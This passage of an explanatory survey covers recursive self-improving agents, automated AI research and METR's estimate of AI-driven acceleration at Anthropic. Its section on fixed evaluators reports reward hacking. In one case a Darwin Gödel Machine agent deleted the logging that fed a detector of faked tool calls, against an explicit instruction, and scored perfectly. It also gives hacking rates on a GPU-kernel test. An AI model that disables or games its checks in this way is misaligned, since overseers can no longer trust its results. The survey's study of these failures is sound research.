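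The changes carried over to other models unevenly. The harness evolved on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. The harness evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini added only about one point when Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran it with either of two Claude models. Those models already scored 32% to 36% with the starting harness, so much of what the search found may have compensated for o3-mini's weaknesses.

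Later systems keep the archive but search it differently. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine as rating an agent by the performance of all its descendants, since an agent with a poor score may still lead to good ones. In the DGM's run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent learn from several of its attempts at once, or from how an agent in another line handled the same task. They report better performance and efficiency on SWE-bench and Polyglot.

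### A better score or a better improver

The DGM relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding tasks is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because editing a harness is a coding task. But fixing a reported bug doesn't require an agent to work out which change to itself would help most. In the DGM, a fixed procedure using o1 did that part.

A direct test of recursion would measure each agent as an improver. Let *I*(*M*) be the gain that agent *M* produces when it has a fixed budget to improve a standard starting agent. For a series of agents *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃, recursion requires

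*I*(*M*₁) < *I*(*M*₂) < *I*(*M*₃).

If the scores rise but *I* stays flat, the system is a search that happens to be searching over agents.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined the agent that solves tasks and the agent that makes edits into one program, in which the editing agent can also rewrite itself. They first ran the system on predicting whether conferences accepted research papers and on designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They then froze the editing agents from those runs and gave them 50 attempts to build a grader for olympiad mathematics, a task the agents had never worked on.

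The original editing agent produced a median gain of 0 in grading accuracy, as did agents from a DGM that people had adapted to the first two jobs. The evolved hyperagents produced a gain of 0.63. Transferring only their editing part gave 0.62, while transferring only their task-solving part gave 0.10. The earlier runs had therefore made the editing agent better at its job. Among other things, it had started recording which changes had helped and why.

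This is good evidence for one step of recursion, but the first grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the 0.63 came from fixing that. The advantage also mostly disappeared in longer runs. When the editing agents could keep changing over 200 attempts, the system reached 0.64 when it started from the evolved hyperagents and 0.61 when it started from the original one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the system a head start but did not clearly raise the level it could reach. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

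### A research agent that rewrites itself

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to agents that do AI research. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, and submits its best version. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code and tests the result. The system keeps a rewrite only if it scores higher than the best version so far.

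The rewrites can change which earlier attempt the research agent builds on, what it remembers, how it words its prompts and which version it submits. The language model, the tasks, the budget and the rule for accepting rewrites stay fixed. The research agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7.

Srikanth and colleagues measure research efficiency as the score an agent reaches on a fixed budget that covers both its tokens and the cost of running its code. An agent therefore can't raise its score by spending more. But this measure doesn't show how much money a new agent saves. To find that, they would have to measure how much the old agent needs to spend to match the new one's score, as pretraining researchers do for a compute-efficiency gain.

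During a run, the research agent sees only a public score for each attempt. The system grades the submitted code on private data:

grade = average private score over all the tasks.

About a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected beat the best agent on the public score but not on the private one. Without the private score, the system might have accepted them.

Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by Weco's own production agent, which people had developed over two years. In two more runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

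Later improvements did not come faster. The system accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so five came in the first 47 steps and two in the remaining 52. The number of acceptances is also weak evidence of progress because, as with Karpathy's autoresearch loop, some would happen by luck. If none of the 99 rewrites had any effect, the system would still accept about four of them, which is close to the average number accepted across the three runs.

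The tests on other benchmarks are much better evidence, because they had no influence on which rewrites the system kept:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest rating) | MLE-Bench (percentile, 0 to 1) | WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | FML-Bench (improvement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1,536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Step 47 | 1,713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Step 85 | 1,790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
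| Weco's production agent | 1,511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

The agents clearly improved, but nearly all of the gain came by step 47. After that, only the ALE-Bench result, on programming contests, rose by more than the margin of error. The weather result comes from a single task that each agent attempted three times, though it looks impressive because the search never used such a task. The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco agent, so it had plenty of room to improve.

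The most useful changes were sensible engineering. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring attempt and put its entire history into each prompt. The final agent divides its attempts among five strategies, favoring those that have worked while still trying the others. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller on these benchmarks and left more money for experiments. Some changes did nothing. For example, a rule meant to stop the agent from submitting a version that had scored well by luck never affected which version it chose.

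In the main run, Weco's production agent made all the rewrites, and each accepted agent served only as the code for the next rewrite. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test", in which the step-47 agent did the rewriting in the outer loop. They compared it with the production agent, starting both from the same research agent and giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs.

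The most ambitious claim about AIDE² is therefore unproven. The system found a better research agent, but that agent was not clearly better at finding the next one. The production agent is not an ancestor of the step-47 agent, so even a clear result against it would not show how much the run had improved the agent's ability to find better agents. Testing the starting agent in the outer loop too would help measure that improvement.

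### What fixed weights allow

All of these systems leave the model's weights unchanged. A harness can still improve results a lot by having the model try again, test its work and look up what it did before. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final AIDE² harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting harness. But on MLE-Bench, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

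The gain is limited because the same model still has to produce every idea. If the harness can recognise success, repeated attempts are practical when the model succeeds one time in ten, but not when it succeeds one time in a million. Some gains also come from fixing a fault, which can happen only once. For example, the starting AIDE² harness sometimes crashed because its prompts had grown too long for the model. Once the prompts are short, shortening them further helps much less.

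*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off when the set of changes an agent can make stays fixed, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. New tools might enlarge the set even if the weights stay fixed. Current coding agents do level off, but so did human programmers before they had AI tools, and by the paper's own account, its data can't identify the cause. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest letting the DGM rewrite the script that trains its model. This would remove the limit of fixed weights but make each test of a rewrite far more expensive.

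### The evaluator they cannot change

In the DGM, AIDE² and the main hyperagent experiments, people wrote the tests and the agents had no permission to change them. This is because the loop keeps whatever raises the score, and if an agent can edit the scoring program, that is usually the easiest way to raise it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues saw something close to this when they used the DGM to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a very long prompt, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and an invented result as plain text without using the tool. To detect this, they had the harness add special markers to its log whenever the model actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. One agent got a perfect score after only two edits in its lineage by removing the code that logged the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone.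 The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. Another agent made progress without disabling the detector and scored 1.67 out of 2, so a system that kept only the top scorer would have kept the agent that disabled it.

The agents couldn't see the checking code in that run, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues report that agents cheated more often when they could see it. Hiding the code didn't prevent cheating, because the agent still controlled the log that the checker read. A secure evaluator has to collect its own evidence as well as run its own code.

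AIDE² had a more benign case. One task's private scoring script abandoned all test cases if a single one failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the fault instead of exploiting it. But the patch means the agent could affect the evaluator to some extent, and part of its higher score may come from the script crashing less often. A separate test had agents write code for graphics chips, which can be fast in isolation but slow or broken in real use. The rate of reward hacking on this test fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, which is encouraging but amounts to 9 fewer cases out of 38.

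A fixed evaluator also limits what a system can become, because it can't reward abilities that its tests don't measure. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest letting the tasks change along with the agents, and they have preliminary results from letting agents change how the system selects parents. In theory, a Gödel machine may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better by the old one's standard. Practical systems could approximate this rule by judging each change to the tests against a second, fixed set of tests, but the second set would have the same limits.

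*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) tries searching for improvements without task scores. Its agents explore different changes, read the code and combine the parts that seem compatible. This avoids testing every candidate and leaves no score to game. But the model must then use its own judgement to decide what to keep, and if it misunderstands why one change helps, it will make the same mistake when it reviews the next.

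## Choosing research questions and judging results

In almost every experiment described so far, people made the hardest decisions before the agent started, choosing the problem and the measure of progress. An agent that lowers a loss or raises a benchmark score is carrying out an experiment already specified, even if it tries hundreds of its own changes. Someone still has to choose the experiment and interpret the result.

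AI companies regard choosing research questions and judging results as their researchers' main remaining contribution. Anthropic illustrates this with the stages of a career, in which new staff fix a bug that someone else has described, experienced staff get a goal and find their own method, and the most senior staff decide which problems are worth working on. The company says Claude can now often do the first two. Deciding what to work on also matters more as the work itself becomes easier to carry out. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools with Claude than it can pursue, so someone has to turn most of them down.

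### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished research paper, then asked the paper's authors to grade the agents' work. Because the paper is unpublished, the agents can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the same problem. The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference, but a developer can submit many and report only the acceptances. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reviewed the same papers twice, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the papers it had accepted.

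Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The Personas paper asked whether researchers could break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing its weights. The TabPFN paper looked at models that make predictions from tables of data, and sought a detector that raises an alarm when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and web access.

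The authors rejected both of the resulting papers:

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but the only such error was a bug in the harness. The agents also started with sensible ideas, which the graders said resembled their own early approaches.

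The agents ran into trouble when those ideas failed. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, after small tests mostly on data it had altered artificially. With more than 100 hours left, it concluded that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper saying so, instead of designing a better test. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The Personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods. The first gave some encouraging results, and the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours.

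Criticism from a second copy of the model didn't help the agents much. This reviewer read the drafts without seeing how the agents had produced them, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed them with minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

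An AI reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad would be very valuable, because developers could use it as a verifier to train models to do better research. The rejections are encouraging, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Giving the same reviewer the original authors' papers, along with other human work of known quality, would be an easy way to test whether it can tell the difference.

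Kirgis and colleagues also gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of earlier pilot runs and asked it to fix the harness to prevent the same failures. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none of them seemed to address the main problems. The AIDE² system had improved its harness, but it had scores from many tasks to guide it, whereas Fable 5 had to work out from the logs what had gone wrong.

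### What two cases can show

Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would fail. An agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and NeurIPS rejects most papers people submit. The details of the failures are better evidence, because both scores were close to the bottom of the scale and both agents gave up on promising ideas after weak tests. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. That agent did find a real dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to produce anything novel.

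There are several reasons for caution. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the problem. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report finding nothing worth publishing. The study also had no human control. The original teams had months and much more chip time, and nobody knows how a skilled researcher would have done with six days and no prior work on the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they published the reviews and most of the logs so others could check their interpretation.

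None of this easily explains why an agent would stop early with most of its budget left. The results may already be out of date, though, because Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Kirgis and colleagues also couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic has tested much smaller decisions. It took Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when the researcher took a step that sent the session off course for a while. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then chose between the proposal and what the researcher had done. It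 chose the proposal from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

These figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are good, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. Its proposal would then win

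0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the comparisons. If one decision in ten is a detour, that is 24%. It reaches half only if *d* is about 0.68, so researchers would have to go wrong in more than two thirds of their decisions before the judge preferred Claude's proposals overall. The proposals could still be useful as a second opinion, but the researcher would need to know when to listen, and noticing that a plan is about to become a detour is a large part of good judgement.

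The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments. Some of it could be luck, since each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points with 129 moments. A bigger concern is that the judge might favour proposals similar to what it would have written, and newer Claude models might write more like it does. Anthropic used the second set of moments to check for this kind of bias. The 20% result shows that the judge doesn't always side with Claude, but it could still have a milder preference.

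Hindsight also distorts the results for both sets. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out, but nobody had tried the model's. The researcher's choice was a known mistake in the first set and a known success in the second, which probably pushed the 64% up and the 20% down. A fairer test would restart some of the sessions from the chosen moment, follow both proposals and compare the results.

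Anthropic argues that daily research is largely a chain of such decisions, so a model that makes them well should eventually be able to run an investigation. The shadow evaluations are a reason to doubt this. The agents in them made many good small decisions, such as rerunning an experiment or rechecking a suspicious statistic that turned out to be wrong, but they never questioned the project as a whole.

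### The weak-to-strong project

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more impressive result, in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are. The agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under a weak model's supervision. Their score was the share of a gap that they recovered:

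share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between them in about a week, while the agents recovered 97% using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computation. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the humans' result would be 64.6% and the agents' 79.4%.

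The two people probably worked about 80 hours between them, a tenth of the agents' total. But the agents cost only about $22.50 an hour, so a company could easily afford the extra time. The agents also proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents could quickly see whether an idea had worked. Kirgis and colleagues therefore group the project with tasks that have a fixed score, like the speedruns and post-training contests. The rubric also gave the agents no reason to prefer methods that work on larger models, and Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". A good researcher might have given up some of the 97% for a method that did. The project is strong evidence that agents can choose experiments well when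 people have decided what to score and the agents get the score quickly.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

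The definition sets no required success rate for the intern and allows plenty of human help. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That is weak evidence about what agents could do, since deciding what to work on takes far fewer words than writing code, and researchers may prefer to decide for themselves. But the company says that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

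OpenAI updated *Research acceleration* (2026) with newer figures in November. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. Part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

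Success also varied by type of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models. They completed 29% of those that involved building environments to train and test models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report.

Agents did better at analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), which seems to contradict the idea that interpretation is their weak point. But failures in analysis are harder to see, because a wrong interpretation of an experiment can look convincing, while broken software usually stops working. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

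OpenAI also asked its researchers who came up with the core ideas behind its recent models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said their own idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are a few people's recollections, but it makes sense that Codex would contribute ideas first in pretraining, where a small experiment can quickly test an idea.

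### Time horizons and their ceiling

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finding where the curve crosses 50%. This requires enough long tasks that the model can't do, and METR has been running out of them. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly saturated the larger set too. METR could therefore say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, which it described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

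METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented an updated version with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. But models were weaker on tasks that required judgement than on coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

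Time horizons also make some periods of progress look faster than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

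By Anthropic's figures, the horizon of its models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. The first year's increase was 22-fold, but it crossed most of the easy range, so the second year's eightfold increase, or one doubling every four months, is a safer guide to the trend.

AI agents look much less capable on real work inside companies than in forecasts based on capability scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes for Google. The forecasts, which convert capability scores into time horizons, give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from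 June to October than those forecasts implied.

The gap is real, but the 33-fold figure probably overstates it. The forecasts extrapolate beyond METR's measurements, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. METR's own 80% figure for Mythos Preview is 4 hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, although the models differ. Much of that 15-fold difference could come from how people measure task length. METR times programmers with general skills, and Naam notes that an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

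The result also depends on the choice of an 80% threshold. If a curve like METR's passes through OpenAI's October figures of 46% and 35%, it gives an 80% success rate on tasks of about 15 minutes and a 50% success rate on tasks of a little over two hours. Success at OpenAI falls only slowly as tasks get longer, which suggests that many failures have little to do with length and may come from unclear instructions or unfamiliar internal tools. If so, agents could become much more reliable on short tasks without any new ability to do long ones.

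### Can training supply judgement?

Anthropic thinks AI systems may eventually learn "research taste", just as they learned to explain jokes and solve riddles, and it sees the next-step results as an early sign of this. It concedes that more computation and data might not produce the judgement that separates great researchers from competent ones. If so, progress would stall until someone found a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. Anthropic considers such a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has kept improving.

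The case for doubt rests on how current models learn. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer almost immediately. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as it is for a new research direction. Suppose a developer wanted 100,000 scored attempts at projects like those in the shadow evaluations. At $3,000 each, the model usage alone would cost $300 million, which the largest companies could afford. But if an expert needed one working day to grade each paper, grading them all would take about 400 years of work. AI reviewers could do it much faster, but the model might learn to get higher scores without doing better research, which is the usual risk when one model rewards another.

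*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues more broadly that nobody gets good at most things without practice, that AI companies lack the data for models to practise on, and that automated researchers can't make up for this because they can't evaluate success at tasks they don't yet understand. This is a good argument about skills from elsewhere in the economy, but it is weaker for AI research because AI companies have detailed records of their own experiments and how they turned out. Anthropic turned 256 moments from such records into a test, and it could use many more for training. However, the records cover only what researchers actually tried, and a session that lasts a few hours gives little evidence of whether the project was worth doing.

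People develop good judgement from perhaps a few dozen projects, plus reading and advice from colleagues, so it can't require 100,000 graded attempts. Models have also read far more papers than any person, but in the shadow evaluations this helped the agents propose ideas more than it helped them decide when to abandon one.

Models' judgement will most likely improve unevenly. A model can practise predicting which change to the training data will lower a small model's loss, because it gets an answer within hours. Feedback is much slower and less certain for designing an evaluation that experts find useful, or for deciding that a line of research is a dead end. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. One of OpenAI's pretraining researchers told the company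 that they were still better than AI at knowing which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would last long.

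## How much AI is speeding up the laboratories

AI can speed up a company's research before it has good research judgement. If researchers can test ten ideas in the time they used to spend on one, the company may improve its models faster even though people still choose the ideas and interpret the results. The best public evidence that this is happening is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind these conclusions from the public version, so outsiders can check only part of the argument.

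### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR also studied internal records. Its list of them, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, the computation used in each area of training, headcount, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

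NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. Anthropic did give it free use of its models for the work, though. Anthropic could refuse requests for especially sensitive data and remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing information.

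### Two years of benchmark progress in one

The evidence that readers can examine is mostly the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR compared how fast it rose in two periods:

acceleration = (AECI points gained per year since October 2025) / (AECI points gained per year before then).

The result was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved about as much in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

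Anthropic has not released the three newest models in the comparison, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that their training runs finished between July and October. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline by using the day when most Anthropic employees got access to each. The unreleased models matter a lot to the result because, as thezvi points out, with released models alone one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend.

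The AECI scores that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published a month later allow a rough check. They rise from 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 16 points a year, and reach 186.3 for the best internal model in November 2026. If the early rate held until October 2025, the score would then have been about 151. The remaining 35 points would have come in 13 months, or 33 points a year, which is 2.1 times the earlier rate. This ratio depends heavily on the assumed score for October 2025. If that score was 157, the ratio drops to 1.3.

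METR's own estimate is sensitive in a similar way. Brinsa explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. An index of this kind has no natural unit, so the test results alone can't determine how far apart the hardest tasks should be on the scale. Placing them further apart makes recent progress look faster.

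Two other ways of reading the scores both give a smaller figure of 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, in which case part of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a real but much smaller acceleration, to 1.4 times the old rate rather than 1.9. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports his argument that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. For example, if the old rate was 15 points a year and the latest year brought 28.5, the rate could have risen to 1.9 times the old one. It could also have risen to 21 points a year, 1.4 times the old one, with a single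 jump of 7.5 points on top. Progress after the jump would show which explanation is right. METR thought that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible.

METR based its overall conclusion on more than the index. Most of the team believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though some disagreed. Those who held this view would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range is more useful than the statistical interval because it reflects doubts that the interval leaves out.

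*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, lists reasons the estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that a program can check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated the practical effect of new models. For example, Rodriguez notes that scores on mathematics tests have hardly accelerated, even though AI has begun to help solve famous open problems.

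### Ruling out computation and estimating AI's share

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training computation faster than before. Anthropic uses more computation every year, but capability rises by roughly the same amount each time computation is multiplied by a given factor, so computation speeds up progress only if it grows faster than before. Suppose computation used to grow fourfold a year and supplied half of the old rate of progress. For computation alone to double the overall rate, its contribution would have to triple, which would require 64-fold growth a year. METR would have noticed growth that fast in the records.

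METR's finding rules out computation as the cause of a lasting change in pace, but it doesn't fully answer Ord. A company can keep to a steady long-run trend in computation and still use it unevenly. One very large run that lifts a single model above the trend could make the pace look faster for a few months.

The acceleration may also have causes other than AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and new data or a research breakthrough could have started it. METR thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but Rodriguez reports that they don't explain why the acceleration has lasted. The timing fits AI better, since the line steepened around the time Claude became good enough to write code for hours without help. AI also plausibly speeds up research by making experiments easier to try. Researchers said people used to skip some because each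 took a day or two to set up, but now, one said, they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

From all this, METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. This judgement is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. METR reached it partly by ruling out alternatives and partly from evidence that Anthropic removed. Anthropic's staff disagree among themselves about AI's share.

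The figure is AI's share of the increase in the rate of improvement, not of the whole rate. If the old rate is 1 and the new one is 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra 1.0. Without AI's growing contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models at a rate of 1.2, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast (2 divided by 1.2). At the ends of METR's range, the same share gives speedups of 1.2 and 2.1 times. The real effect is probably slightly larger, since AI was already helping Anthropic's engineers before October 2025 and the old rate includes that help.

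AI contributes almost entirely by assisting people. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Staff did see early signs of autonomous research in several parts of the training process, and METR expects such research to matter more soon. The rate of progress could therefore have doubled even though agents did poorly when they ran whole research projects alone, because Claude does not have to know when to abandon an idea if a researcher is reading the results.

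### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of the analysis of what might slow progress. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster.

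McCandlish's argument has some merit, because if a new training method is responsible for part of the acceleration, publishing it would speed up other laboratories too. The argument is also convenient for a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of the hidden evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

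There are reasons to give that judgement considerable weight. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that METR's main reason for its conclusion was not the test scores, which were just the main part of its reasoning left unredacted. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. METR's team had not expected to find a large acceleration, and it had already been willing to criticise Anthropic publicly. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

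Part of that criticism was that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. METR also thought the argument neglected the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. METR had already seen a good deal of private material, including a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Six months later, with much better data, METR found the kind of acceleration it had criticized the company for overlooking.

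Outsiders can partly test the conclusion with public data. The economist Karthik Tadepalli did so expecting to undermine it, but ended up convinced, according to Rodriguez. Public data can support the claim that Anthropic's models have improved faster, but can't show that AI caused the acceleration.

### Anthropic's own estimates and its threshold

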